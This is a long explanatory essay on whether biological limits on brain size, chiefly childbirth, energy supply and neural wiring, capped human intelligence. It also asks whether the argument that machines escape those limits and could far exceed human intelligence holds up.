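# Did Brain Size Cap Human Intelligence, and Would Machines Escape the Limit?

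## The argument from brain size, step by step

According to the brain-size argument, machines could become far more intelligent than people because biology limited the size of the human brain, which in turn limited human intelligence, and machines have no such limit. The argument appears in introductory articles on AI risk, reports by philosophers and popular books, usually in a sentence or two leading to another point. Writers who use it seldom spell out its steps. Much of the evidence for and against those steps comes from biology and psychology rather than computing.

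### The human brain

A neuron collects signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse when enough of them arrive together. The pulse travels down the axon, a long, branching fibre, and passes to other neurons at junctions called synapses. Anatomists divide brain tissue into grey matter, which is mostly cell bodies and local connections, and white matter, which is mostly long-range axons. The cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, is grey matter, and the white matter beneath it links its distant parts.

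An adult human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of roughly 1,350 cubic centimetres. It runs on about 20 watts, as much as a dim light bulb. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimates that the brain has 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses and that a neuron can fire at most hundreds of times a second.

Around 2.5 million years ago, the ancestors of modern humans had brains about a third the size of ours. The human brain is larger than a living chimpanzee's by a similar factor, roughly three according to Vinding (2020) in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* and around four according to Yudkowsky (2013) in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Our ancestors' brains tripled in a short time by evolutionary standards and then stopped growing, and the brain-size argument begins by explaining why they stopped.

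### Four premises and a conclusion

In full, the argument runs as follows:

1. Biological constraints stopped the human brain from growing.
2. Brain size is what mainly limited human intelligence.
3. Machines are free of those constraints.
4. Intelligence is a quantity with room above the human level.

Conclusion: machines can far exceed human intelligence.

Premises 1 and 2 are both claims about a bottleneck, the one factor that limits a result, so that improving anything else gains little. A launderette with ten washing machines and one dryer can finish only as many loads as the dryer can take, so an eleventh washing machine wouldn't help it finish more. In premise 1, the bottleneck on brain size is a constraint such as the width of the birth canal. In premise 2, the bottleneck on intelligence is brain size.

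These claims are stronger than they look, because calling something a bottleneck implies that relaxing that constraint alone would have raised the result a good deal. A large head can make birth dangerous without being what stopped brains from growing, and a larger brain can help with thinking even if brain size isn't the main limit on it. Bottlenecks also move. Once the launderette buys more dryers, the washing machines become the limit, and further dryers stand idle.

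### History of the argument

An early argument that machines might far outstrip people rested on machine design rather than brain size. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a poor investment, but thought it fairly probable that at double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. His guess, for which he offered no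 calculation, contains an early form of premise 4, that more spending brings more intelligence and that no particular barrier lies just above the human level.

Good compared brains with computers, but in this discussion he gave no reason why the human brain had stopped at its present size. He put the human cortex at about five billion neurons and expected computers to pulse about a million times faster. Even so, he thought the brain did so many things at once that the machine would probably need a vast number of parts working in parallel. He estimated that simulating a whole brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars for each artificial neuron. He also mentioned an estimate that a whale has about three times as many neurons as a person, and wondered whether some whales might be ultraintelligent.

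*Plenty of Room Above Us*, a 2011 essay, brings childbirth into the argument. It calls the human level a "narrow, accidental, temporary marker", set by the slow firing of neurons and by the size of skull that fits through a primate's birth canal. It later adds metabolism as a limit on the brain, and imagines AI systems as large as buildings or cities. Machines could also have faster signals, longer chains of sequential steps, better rules for forming beliefs and the ability to edit themselves. To show how much room lies above people, the essay argues that the gap between a mouse and a village idiot is far larger than the gap between the village idiot and Einstein, enormous as the second gap looks. This comparison assumes what premise 4 has to establish, that the mouse, the villager and Einstein all sit on one scale and that the scale continues upward.

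The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already suggested in 2009, writing for the online magazine Edge, that human brain power is arguably the main factor limiting the pace of civilization. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the discussion much of its vocabulary. A superintelligence, in his definition, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. One much-quoted sentence, which organism.earth reproduces in a collection of quotations from Bostrom, describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". People filled that niche, he wrote, because they got there first. (Stafforini, another collector of quotations, credits the sentence to a question-and-answer session that Bostrom held on Reddit in 2014.)

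Bostrom's remark depends on timing rather than anatomy. If evolution raises intelligence in small steps, the first species to reach the level that technology requires will be only slightly above it when its civilization begins. This fits the record only loosely, since people with brains of modern size lived for well over a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed. Still, the reasoning does not depend on what stopped the brain from growing, so it still applies if premise 1 is false. It supports only the conclusion that humans are near the bottom of the range of minds that can start a technological civilization, and does not show how far that range extends above them.

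According to Carlsmith's summary of the book's third chapter, Bostrom wrote that cranial volume, metabolism and other factors limit the brain, while a supercomputer can be as large as a warehouse. Bostrom drew the same contrast in a 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, again citing the cranium as the limit on size.

Carlsmith's version is the most cautious of the group. He argues that human thinking depends on an organ with a limited cell count, energy supply, signalling speed and memory, among other things, and that some possible systems would escape some or all of these limits. He concludes that such systems could very likely learn and reason much better than people. His argument does not need the full strength of either premise 1 or premise 2, because it does not depend on which limit stopped the brain from growing or on whether size was the most important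 limit. He also cites differences in ability among people and between species, as well as programs that already match or beat people at tasks such as calculation and game-playing.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2023), in his newsletter *The Intrinsic Perspective*, came closest to stating all four premises together. Artificial networks, he wrote, do not have to run on a body's limited energy, grow from a few thousand genes or fit inside a skull that can pass through a birth canal. Animals with larger brains, particularly relative to their bodies, are more intelligent, and he thought the same rule explained why AI systems improve as developers make them larger. He thought intelligence probably has no limit, so digital brains would keep getting smarter as they grew to ten, a hundred and a thousand times the size of human ones.

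Hoel's example was GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI had released that year. Such a model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which developers tune by having it predict the next piece of text across trillions of words. Hoel guessed that GPT-4 had about a trillion of these numbers, compared with perhaps 100 trillion synapses in a human brain, and treated the two as roughly comparable. He admitted that both figures were uncertain and that the model and the brain differ a great deal in design.

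In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, argued in *The Problem* that the birth canal was a "bottleneck" on the evolution of larger brains, because it can widen only so far before it hinders walking on two legs. By contrast, engineers can sometimes give an AI ten times as much computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. MIRI also cited cases in which machines had already surpassed people. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to playing far better than any human in three days, without studying human games. This is good evidence against a ceiling at the human level in Go, and it doesn't depend on any theory of the brain.

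Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in the same year. In an online supplement to the book, *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, they argue that machines could come close to the physical limits wherever the brain falls short of them. They stress that machines could run faster, work without sleep and be copied, and they treat better thinking as a further gain. They also note that some human groups have dominated others through fairly small advantages in science and planning, with no significant difference in brain size. The example supports their claim that small advantages matter, and it also shows that a lot can change while brain size stays the same.

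Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, suspected that part of its argument draws on a view of human evolution. He wrote that Yudkowsky and Soares may expect machine intelligence to leap ahead once it passes some threshold, as human intelligence passed that of chimpanzees after brains grew several times larger. Kraus thought such a leap was far from certain. He also objected that intelligence is not the same as power. The brain-size argument does not answer that objection, because its conclusion is only about intelligence.

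Only some of these versions depend on the birth canal. AISafety.info, a website that introduces newcomers to AI risk, explains the limit on head size by the canal alone. MIRI also names no other limit on brain size, although it offers the canal as one example of the accidents of biology that held evolution back. If childbirth never constrained the brain, neither passage would explain why human brains are no larger, but their other points, such as the speed of electronic signals, would stand. *Plenty of Room Above Us* and Hoel name the canal among several constraints, so their arguments would be weakened less. Carlsmith's version does not mention the canal and would be unaffected.

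### How each premise could fail

If premise 1 is false, something other than a biological constraint stopped brains from getting bigger. Larger brains may no longer have helped people raise more children than their neighbours. Or a physical limit may apply to brains of any anatomy. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* reports that an elephant's brain is five million times the size of a honeybee's and that signals take more than 100 times longer to cross it. In either case, the other premises could still be true. A bigger brain might have been cleverer, and engineers might be able to build its equivalent. However, a physical limit could also apply to a large computer.

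Some people who expect superintelligent machines doubt premise 2. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the difference between humans and chimpanzees probably comes mostly from the brain's algorithms, the procedures by which it processes information. He argued that if evolution could have produced a human by making the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, four times larger, humans would have evolved much sooner. He still thought that a researcher with three times the normal cranial volume would probably make a large difference. But he expected a fixed amount of computing power to achieve the least if used to run more minds, more if used for larger or faster minds, and the most if used for better-designed minds. If that ranking is right, machines could overtake people through better design even if brain size was never the main limit.

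Vinding shares the doubt but reaches the opposite conclusion. He grants that larger brains explain part of the human advantage over chimpanzees, but he gives great weight to symbolic language and to technology that accumulates over generations. He calls this a zero-to-one difference. A species can make the leap to language only once, so the gap between chimpanzees and people is a poor guide to the gap between people and machines. Carlsmith, who is more sympathetic to the argument, accepts that a single human without help or education would plausibly fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Brain size could also matter a lot up to some point and less beyond it. In Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian argues that adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns.

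Nobody disputes that machines can be larger than a brain that has to fit through a pelvis at birth. Premise 3 is doubtful only if machines, though free of anatomical limits, soon run into others. MIRI grants that computer hardware is, for now, far less energy efficient than the brain. Hoel allowed that a shortage of training data or the cost of training might stall progress for a while, and Good expected the first machine to be exceedingly expensive. The conclusion would still hold if machines reached such limits only after exceeding human ability a thousandfold.

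Premise 4 could be false because intelligence is a collection of separate abilities, with no single amount to increase, or because greater intelligence eventually stops helping. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can learn to play perfectly, and then no opponent, however intelligent, can beat her. If most problems that matter were like that, a machine could think far faster than people and still do little better. In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, another part of their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that intelligence is not a single quantity and that abilities can reach plateaus, but they see no reason why the plateaus should lie close to the human range.

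## Limits set by childbirth and energy supply

Childbirth and the energy a large brain uses are the constraints most often cited in support of premise 1. Both were real burdens on our ancestors, but that alone doesn't make either the bottleneck.

### The obstetrical dilemma

In 1960 the American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described a conflict between upright walking and giving birth, which he called the obstetrical dilemma. Upright walking had given human ancestors a compact pelvis long before their brains became large, and babies' larger heads later had to pass through it. Washburn proposed that evolution had eased the conflict by moving birth to an earlier stage of development, while the head was still small. This would also explain why human newborns are more helpless than other infant primates.

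In 2016 the biologist Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues published a model of why natural selection hasn't eliminated births in which the baby's head is too large for the birth canal. *Humans are not unique* (Grunstra, 2026) explains the model. Larger newborns are healthier and more likely to survive, up to the point where the head no longer fits. The baby then gets stuck, and without surgery mother and child usually die. On a graph, fitness (roughly, the expected number of surviving offspring) rises gradually with newborn size and then drops sharply, so biologists call the process cliff-edge selection.

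The best size for any single baby is the largest that still fits through its mother's pelvis. But heads and pelves vary in size, so if the average birth were exactly at this limit, about half of all babies would be too large to fit. Selection therefore favours an average somewhat below the limit, where the benefit of slightly larger babies balances the loss of the few who no longer fit.

In a simple model, tightness of fit follows a bell curve, and each standard deviation (a measure of spread) of tighter fit adds 5 percent of the maximum fitness, until fitness falls to zero at the point where the baby gets stuck. Average fitness is then highest when the average birth is about two standard deviations short of that point, and about 2 percent of babies get stuck. If each standard deviation adds 10 percent instead, the share of babies who get stuck rises to between 4 and 5 percent.

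The model explains why obstructed births persist, but it also makes them weak evidence for a cap on brain size. Some babies will get stuck in any species where large newborns do better and a wider birth canal has drawbacks, whatever the size of its brain.

### Heads and birth canals in other species

The belief that human birth is uniquely difficult comes largely from the primatologist Adolph Schultz, who compared newborns' heads with mothers' pelvises in the 1940s. Textbooks still reproduce a diagram based on his measurements, in which the human newborn's head nearly fills the opening of the birth canal, while the heads of newborn great apes have plenty of room.

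Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026) redid the comparison in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, using three-dimensional scans of 130 adult female pelves from 29 primate species and measurements of 40 newborn heads. Schultz had measured every species between the two points of bone that matter most in human birth. In other primates, the tightest place involves a lower part of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine, so his method made their birth canals look roomier than they are. With the new measurements, the openings of non-human species were 11 percent smaller on average. The team also measured heads as they usually enter the canal, back of the head first in humans and often face first in other primates.

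Humans still had the tightest fit of any ape, because they combine an unusually large newborn head with an unusually small pelvic opening for an ape of their size. But several smaller primates had tighter fits, including squirrel monkeys, tamarins and galagos (bushbabies). In squirrel monkeys, the ratio of head to opening was 1.92. The head can get through because the mother's pelvic ligaments relax during labour and her hipbones temporarily separate, doubling the area of the opening, which would bring the ratio down to 0.96.

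Part of this comparison is disputed. Another recent study measured the canal lower down and found that chimpanzees have about as tight a fit as humans. Torres-Tamayo and colleagues consider the upper opening a safer basis for comparison because the sacrum can tilt during labour and widen the lower part, and in most species nobody has measured by how much.

A tight fit doesn't always make birth dangerous, either. Japanese macaques have one, yet Grunstra cites a semi-free-ranging population of 112 females in which no mother died in childbirth over 27 years. Squirrel monkeys do worse, with 16 percent of infants stillborn and 34 percent dead within 100 days in one captive colony.

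Grunstra's own review of placental mammals, including wild ones, found that various species have difficult births at least as often as humans. Babies too large for the birth canal are particularly common in species whose young are big and well developed at birth. Hoofed animals, seals and bats all bear large young, though they don't walk upright or have brains like ours. She does not deny that human birth is risky. In 2020, about 223 women worldwide died of causes related to pregnancy or childbirth for every 100,000 live births, though obstructed labour was only one of those causes.

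These comparisons weaken the case that the birth canal capped the human brain. A bushbaby's head can be a tighter fit than a human baby's, so a tight fit does not show that a species has reached the largest brain it can have. Squirrel monkeys also show that a narrow pelvis need not be a fixed barrier. The human pelvis may have less freedom to loosen because it supports an upright body, but it has loosened somewhat. The joint at its front stays unfused throughout life, which is unique among apes.

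### Why the pelvis did not become wider

Washburn's hypothesis implies that walking prevented the pelvis from giving babies more room. The usual argument is that when one foot is off the ground, muscles at the side of the hip have to stop the body from tipping over. The farther apart the hip joints are, the harder those muscles should have to pull, so a wider pelvis should make walking more tiring.

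*Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012) challenged this with measurements of 15 men and women walking and running. The distance between a person's hip joints did not predict the leverage that the muscles had to overcome. Most earlier studies had also found no difference between men and women in the energy used to walk and run, although women have wider pelves. *Take it to the limit* (Cordey, Webb and Haeusler, 2023) objects that tests of pelvic width do not address Washburn's original argument, which was about the shortening of the hipbone.

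Fossils suggest another reason. In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the pelves of a Neanderthal infant from Syria and a young woman from Spain. They compared the woman's pelvis and those of two other adult Neanderthals with the pelves of 112 modern adults. Neanderthals also had large-brained babies, but the parts of their pelvis that matter for walking differed from ours, while the size of the birth canal differed between the sexes in much the same way in both species. Modern women have roomier birth canals than men without having hip joints farther apart for their size, partly because the heads of their thighbones are smaller.

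The team concluded that the main conflict is probably between birth and the pelvic floor, the sheet of muscle that closes the bottom of the pelvis and holds up the organs above it. The floor carries a lot of weight in an upright animal, and it has to span a wider gap when the pelvic opening is larger. This interpretation is based on only three adult Neanderthals, two of them female.

Data from living people support the same conclusion. Wells, Bezerra and colleagues (2026), in *Organ Size and Metabolic Rate Co-Vary with Dimensions of the Obstetric Pelvis*, summarise a large study that used the UK Biobank, a health database of about half a million British adults. Narrower birth canals were associated with fewer pelvic-floor disorders but more obstructed labour and emergency caesareans. Wider ones were associated with more hip arthritis and a slower walking pace. The slower pace suggests that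 walking has some part in the trade-off. It doesn't contradict the findings on energy, since someone can walk more slowly without using more energy per step.

The same study estimated that genetic differences account for 25 to 40 percent of the variation in the size of the canal. Selection could therefore have widened it if the benefits had outweighed the drawbacks. Women with large heads also tend to have roomier pelves. Wells and colleagues studied 68 young women of South Asian ancestry and found that those with larger organs and more muscle, who can probably support a larger fetus, had larger pelves as well. These are only correlations, and differences in height explain part of them, but they fit the idea that evolution can enlarge the baby and the canal together.

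### Brain growth after birth

The birth canal limits the size of a newborn's head, and most human brain growth happens after birth. A newborn's brain has a volume of 350 to 400 cubic centimetres, compared with an adult average of about 1,350. According to Cordey and colleagues, a human newborn's brain is 28 percent the size of its mother's, while the average in other primates is 43 percent.

The birth canal could therefore have capped adult brain size only if something else kept evolution from adding more growth after birth. The demands of a longer childhood may have been one such limit. A child whose brain takes longer to mature depends on adults for longer, and a mother with slow-growing children may have fewer of them. Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* that human ancestors overcame this problem because others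 helped mothers raise their young. The energy needed for growth may have been another limit. According to *From fossils to mind* (2023), a child's brain uses more than 60 percent of the body's resting energy when it is forming connections fastest.

Earlier birth is another way humans could evolve larger adult brains without a wider pelvis, but researchers disagree about how early human babies already are. They are born about seven months early compared with other great apes if judged by the share of adult brain size present at birth, but only two months early according to a model that takes into account body weight, brain size and way of life. Even earlier birth would probably do harm. Burkart and colleagues cite a study of 1.2 million Danish children in which earlier birth went with lower school grades. In a subset of 227,403 men, IQ scores at 18 also fell with the degree of prematurity,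 even after the researchers allowed for malformations and family background. A larger adult brain doesn't require an earlier birth, though, because a baby could be born at the same time with the same size of head and grow more brain afterwards.

Dunsworth and colleagues asked how much wider the pelvis would have to be for human babies to be born with about 40 percent of their adult brain size, as chimpanzees are. They took this to mean a brain of 640 cubic centimetres. The baby's head would be 11 to 12 centimetres across instead of about 9, so the birth canal would need up to 3 centimetres more room. They reported that an increase of that size is within the range found among women today. Their estimate may be too high, because 40 percent of a 1,350 cubic centimetre adult brain is 540.

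### The mother's metabolism

Dunsworth and colleagues proposed that a mother's energy supply, rather than her pelvis, determines when pregnancy ends. Over several months, most people can't sustain energy use above about 2 to 2.5 times their basal metabolic rate, the rate at complete rest. Tour de France cyclists reach four or five times that rate, but only for the length of the race. Pregnant women reach about twice their normal basal rate by the sixth month and, on this hypothesis, can't go much higher. The fetus's energy needs keep rising at an increasing rate, and a tenth month of growth would take the mother past about 2.1 times her basal rate, so labour begins. A newborn grows more slowly than a fetus, so its mother can still meet its energy needs.

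Comparisons with other primates gave the hypothesis some support. Human pregnancy lasts 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the same body weight, and a human newborn's brain is 47 percent larger than a gorilla's. These findings are hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution shortened human pregnancy.

The evidence for the ceiling was thin, as it came from one study of 12 British women. Cordey and colleagues combined 12 studies covering 303 women in eight countries. In four of the studies, average energy use had passed 2.1 times the basal rate by the 36th week, and in one it reached 2.39. Across the studies, average energy use rose steadily until birth instead of levelling off. The researchers also calculated that a baby would have to weigh 4.9 kilograms at 40 weeks, well above the weight of most newborns, for its needs to push its mother past 2.1 times the basal rate.

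Both sides cite twins. *Maternal-fetal conflict and the timing of birth* (2025) treats multiple births as evidence that energy supply matters, because twins arrive earlier and smaller than single babies, and triplets earlier and smaller still, well before their heads are too big for the birth canal. Cordey and colleagues reply that a mother who can nourish twins could nourish one larger baby. Twins don't settle the question, because an overstretched womb could also bring on labour early.

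So it seems unlikely that labour begins because the mother has reached a fixed limit on her energy use. Burkart and colleagues point out that a mother's energy use peaks while she is breastfeeding, which suggests that she has some capacity to spare during pregnancy. Even so, they hold that both the pelvis and the mother's metabolism prevent later birth. *An evolutionary genomic perspective on preterm birth, genome editing, and pregnancy* (2026) also names both constraints.

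A broader hypothesis is that brain size depends on how much energy a mother can provide early in her child's development. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (2013) concludes that no single energy hypothesis works for all mammals, but that this one is well supported for apes and humans. The hypothesis is more relevant to the brain-size argument than the timing of labour, because a shortage of milk could restrict brain growth after birth.

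### The energy cost of a neuron

An adult brain also takes energy to run. In *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2011) estimated how much glucose brains use per neuron by combining published measurements of glucose use with her group's neuron counts for mice, rats, squirrels, macaques, baboons and humans. The human brain had more than 1,200 times as many neurons as the mouse brain, yet glucose use per neuron varied by a factor of only 1.4 across the six species. It did not rise consistently with brain size or neuron size.

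Her average is about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons. At that rate, the 86 billion neurons of a human brain should use about 516 kilocalories a day, or 25 watts, slightly more than the usual estimate of 20. Direct measurements of glucose use in human brains give about 485 kilocalories a day. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's weight and uses about 20 percent of its energy, but on these figures any mammal's brain with that many neurons would use about the same amount.

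The average combines neurons that use very different amounts of energy. Most neurons are in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, and use little energy. A neuron in the cortex uses nearly 20 times as much as one in the cerebellum. A billion extra cortical neurons would use about 16 kilocalories a day, so doubling the 16 billion in the human cortex would take about 250 more kilocalories a day. The rule is based on only six species and may have exceptions, but it allows a rough estimate of how much energy a larger brain would have needed.

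### Feeding hours and body size

Gorillas can weigh three times as much as people, but their brains are only about a third the size. Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel (2012), in *Metabolic constraint imposes tradeoff between body size and number of brain neurons*, explained this by the number of hours in a day. They took 11 species of primate, from marmosets to gorillas, and estimated each one's daily energy needs from its weight. Dividing by the hours it spends feeding gave its intake per hour. For an animal weighing M kilograms, this came to 25.352 × M^0.526 kilocalories. The body itself needs 70 × M^0.75 kilocalories a day. An animal that feeds for H hours and has N billion neurons breaks even when

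H × 25.352 × M^0.526 = 70 × M^0.75 + 6 × N

Under the two exponents, doubling an animal's weight raises its hourly energy intake by 44 percent but its body's energy needs by 68 percent, so large primates have to spend more of the day eating and have less energy left for a brain.

A 70-kilogram person living on a wild primate's diet would take in about 237 kilocalories an hour. The body would need 1,694 kilocalories a day and the brain another 516, which would take 9.3 hours of feeding, including more than two for the brain. Great apes seldom sustain more than eight hours of feeding a day for long. Orangutans lose weight when fruit is scarce, and gorillas feed for up to ten hours only in extreme conditions. A 70-kilogram primate that fed for eight hours a day could support about 33 billion neurons, roughly as many as a gorilla has. A gorilla would need another 122 billion neurons and more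 than two extra hours of feeding a day to have a brain that made up 2 percent of its weight, as ours does.

Fonseca-Azevedo and Herculano-Houzel applied the same equation to extinct relatives of humans. *Australopithecus* and *Homo habilis* would have needed to spend a little over seven hours a day feeding, about as long as living apes do. *Homo erectus*, with an estimated 62 billion neurons, would have needed more than eight hours, and later species more than nine. The researchers concluded that *Homo erectus* must have found a better way to eat, probably by cooking, which makes food easier to chew and digest.

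A weakness of the model is that the researchers didn't measure how much the animals ate in an hour, but calculated it from their estimated needs and feeding times. The model gives about the right feeding times for chimpanzees and gorillas partly because those figures went into it. The diets also came from living non-human primates, most of which eat mainly plants. National Geographic noted in its coverage that gorillas eat a lot of leaves, which yield few calories for the time spent. Our ancestors could have got more calories for their time by eating meat, cooked or raw.

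### Cooking and other ways to pay

Cornélio, de Bittencourt-Navarrete and colleagues (2016) made this objection in detail in *Human Brain Expansion during Evolution Is Independent of Fire Control and Cooking*. They kept the estimated energy use of 6 kilocalories per billion neurons and raised the body's needs to allow for moderate exercise, but did not assume that hourly intake depended on body weight. At 500 kilocalories an hour, a 70-kilogram person with 86 billion neurons needs about six hours a day to find enough food, even with the higher needs. Modern hunter-gatherers such as the Hadza of Tanzania spend three to five hours a day looking for food and bring in 430 to 1,000 kilocalories an hour.

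The two models give very different results for the gorilla. Cornélio and colleagues calculated that a 110-kilogram gorilla could go from 33 billion neurons to about 60 billion by losing 10 kilograms, if it kept eating the same amount. In the 2012 model, a lighter gorilla also takes in less food per hour, so over an eight-hour day the same weight loss would support only about 8 billion extra neurons. The difference therefore comes mostly from assumptions about how much food an animal can get in an hour.

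The team had two further arguments against the idea that cooking allowed human brains to grow. Brain volume rose fairly steadily over the past four million years, and it had already increased a great deal by about 790,000 years ago, the date of the earliest strong evidence that humans controlled fire. The team also fed mice raw or cooked beef for four days and found no difference in the animals' weight.

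Neither argument rules out cooking. Small fires leave few traces after a million years, and an earlier experiment with mice found that cooking helped. Hunter-gatherers today cook their food and have better tools than *Homo erectus* did, so their hourly yields can't show how much energy a raw diet would have provided. But the hypothesis that cooking was necessary has lost much of its support. Meat and stone tools could have provided at least part of the same benefit.

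Humans may also have supported a larger brain by using more energy overall. The magazine Research Features reports that a team including the anthropologist Herman Pontzer concluded that humans had evolved a faster metabolism than other apes, and that this helped to support larger brains, more children and longer lives. An older hypothesis held that a smaller gut freed energy for the brain, but a comparison of 100 mammal species found no such trade-off once researchers accounted for body fat.

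### How binding the limits were

Energy probably limited brain size more than childbirth did for most of human evolution, because every added neuron needs food for life, while a narrow pelvis affects the brain directly only at birth. Yet energy doesn't seem to have set a fixed maximum, and our ancestors repeatedly found ways to meet the demand. A forager who gathers 430 kilocalories an hour would need about eight more minutes a day to feed another 10 billion neurons. That is little extra work in a good season, though it could matter in a famine or to a mother feeding a young child. The need for more food stops brains from evolving to be larger only when the burden outweighs the benefit, so energy alone can't explain why growth stopped. The explanation also depends on whether selection still favoured more intelligence.

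The birth canal was a firmer limit on brain size in newborns than in adults, where its effect is harder to establish. A wider canal would have allowed larger heads at birth, but whether adult brains would also have become larger depends on the energy needed for growth during childhood, which a wider pelvis wouldn't reduce. The evidence doesn't support MIRI's description of the canal as the bottleneck, although it may have been one of several pressures against larger brains.

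Caesareans have removed much of this limit where women can get them, since a surgeon can deliver a baby whose head is too big for the birth canal. Mothers and babies still die from obstructed labour where the operation isn't available. Mitteroecker and colleagues expect caesareans to gradually increase the share of babies too large for the canal, because more of the mothers and babies who would once have died now survive.

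Ample food has done even more to remove the limit on feeding time. Doubling the brain's neurons would take another 516 kilocalories a day, about the amount in 130 grams of sugar. But more food does not necessarily let a pregnant woman's body use energy faster, so a metabolic ceiling in pregnancy, if there is one, may still apply to well-fed mothers.

This does not mean that human brains should now be growing noticeably. For larger brains to evolve, people who have them would need to have more surviving children over many generations, and caesareans have been common for only a few. Larger brains might also have other problems. The neuroscientist Michel Hofman argues that pelvic anatomy does not set the limit on brain size, and looks for the limit in the brain's own wiring.

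## Limits set by the brain's own wiring

Even if childbirth and food had not constrained brain size, the parts of a larger human brain would have been farther apart and would have needed more and longer axons to connect them. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that this problem sets the real limit on brain size. He puts the limit at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of a modern human brain, and thinks a larger brain would work less efficiently.

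### Why connections outgrow cells

If every unit in a network has its own fibre to every other unit, a network of U units needs U(U − 1) fibres. Ten units need 90 fibres and twenty need 380, so doubling the units more than quadruples the fibres. The fibres also have to be longer, because the larger network takes up more space.

In *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain*, Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick calculated how the number of links per element would affect a brain's size and speed. They assumed a million billion synapses, axons that carry signals at 10 metres a second, and a delay of 2 milliseconds at each synapse. If every element were linked directly to every other, a signal would reach its target in one step, but the brain would be 100 metres across and the signal could take ten seconds to arrive. With only two links per element, the brain could shrink to 1.25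 centimetres across, but a signal would then pass through about 50 synapses, which would take 100 milliseconds. With 10,000 links per element, their figure for a real brain, a signal needs only four steps. The brain is about 10 centimetres across, and the signal spends roughly 10 milliseconds in axons and another 10 at synapses.

Real brains come close to this compromise by keeping most connections short. Hofman estimates that each module (a cluster of neurons that work together) in the human cortex links directly to about a thousand others and can reach the rest in about two steps.

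### Grey matter and white matter

Even with mostly local connections, wiring takes up a larger share of the brain as brains get bigger. Comparing monkeys, apes and humans, Hofman found that grey matter volume scales with brain volume to the power 0.985, and white matter volume to the power 1.241. Doubling the size of a primate brain therefore multiplies its grey matter by about 1.98 and its white matter by about 2.36. White matter makes up 9 percent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 percent of a human's. For a primate brain of 3,000 cubic centimetres, Hofman's formula predicts 1,470 cubic centimetres of white matter, about half the brain.

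Geometry can explain why white matter grows faster than grey matter as brains get larger. Zhang and Sejnowski, in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, assumed that the cortex has much the same structure everywhere and that its long fibres are arranged compactly. If each patch of cortex sends out a similar bundle of long fibres, the number of bundles grows with the amount of grey matter. The average length of a bundle grows with the width of the brain, which is roughly proportional to the cube root of its volume. Multiplying number by length, white matter grows as grey matter to a power slightly below 4/3. The power would be 4/3 if the cortex were not slightly thicker in larger brains.

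Despite this extra wiring, larger brains are less well connected than smaller ones. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* compared brain scans from 14 primate species whose brains differed in size by a factor of 350. The larger brains had lower connectivity overall, particularly between distant regions, and signals had to take longer routes through the network. The two hemispheres also differed more in how they were wired. It is less clear whether the same pattern holds among people. *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size* cites a study in which larger human brains had proportionally less grey matter, but the corresponding difference in white matter was not statistically significant.

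Larger brains have more specialised areas, and their left and right hemispheres divide up more of the work. These features may be a way of coping with the shortage of connections. The neurobiologist Mark Changizi told Scientific American that they reduce the need for long-distance connections and don't show that a brain is smarter.

### Conduction delay and the thickness of axons

Longer axons also take longer to carry a signal, unless they conduct it faster. Axons can evolve to conduct faster by becoming thicker or by gaining a fatty insulating sheath called myelin. The pulse jumps between gaps in the sheath, so a myelinated axon conducts about ten times as fast as an unmyelinated one of the same diameter.

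Thicker axons carry signals faster but take up much more space. A bare axon has to be four times as wide to carry signals twice as fast, so each centimetre takes up 16 times the volume. In an axon with myelin, speed rises roughly in proportion to diameter, so doubling the speed takes four times the volume.

Cochrane and colleagues calculated how little a brain would gain from thicker axons. If doubling the speed of its axons quadrupled the brain's volume, the brain would be 1.59 times as wide. Signals would travel twice as fast over 1.59 times the distance, a gain of only about 25 percent, and the extra blood vessels would reduce that to about 15 percent. This estimate is optimistic, because axons that cross a wider brain have to be longer as well as thicker. In a brain made entirely of insulated axons, doubling every axon's width would also double its length, and signals would arrive no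 sooner.

The same difficulty affects the nerves of large animals. More et al. (2010), in *Scaling of sensorimotor control*, give an example in which a larger animal needs eight axons to match the sensory resolution a smaller animal gets from one. To match the smaller animal's reaction time as well, each axon needs four times the cross-section, so the nerve needs 32 times the cross-section of the smaller animal's single axon. They conclude that over a big enough difference in body size, the nerves would have to be impossibly thick.

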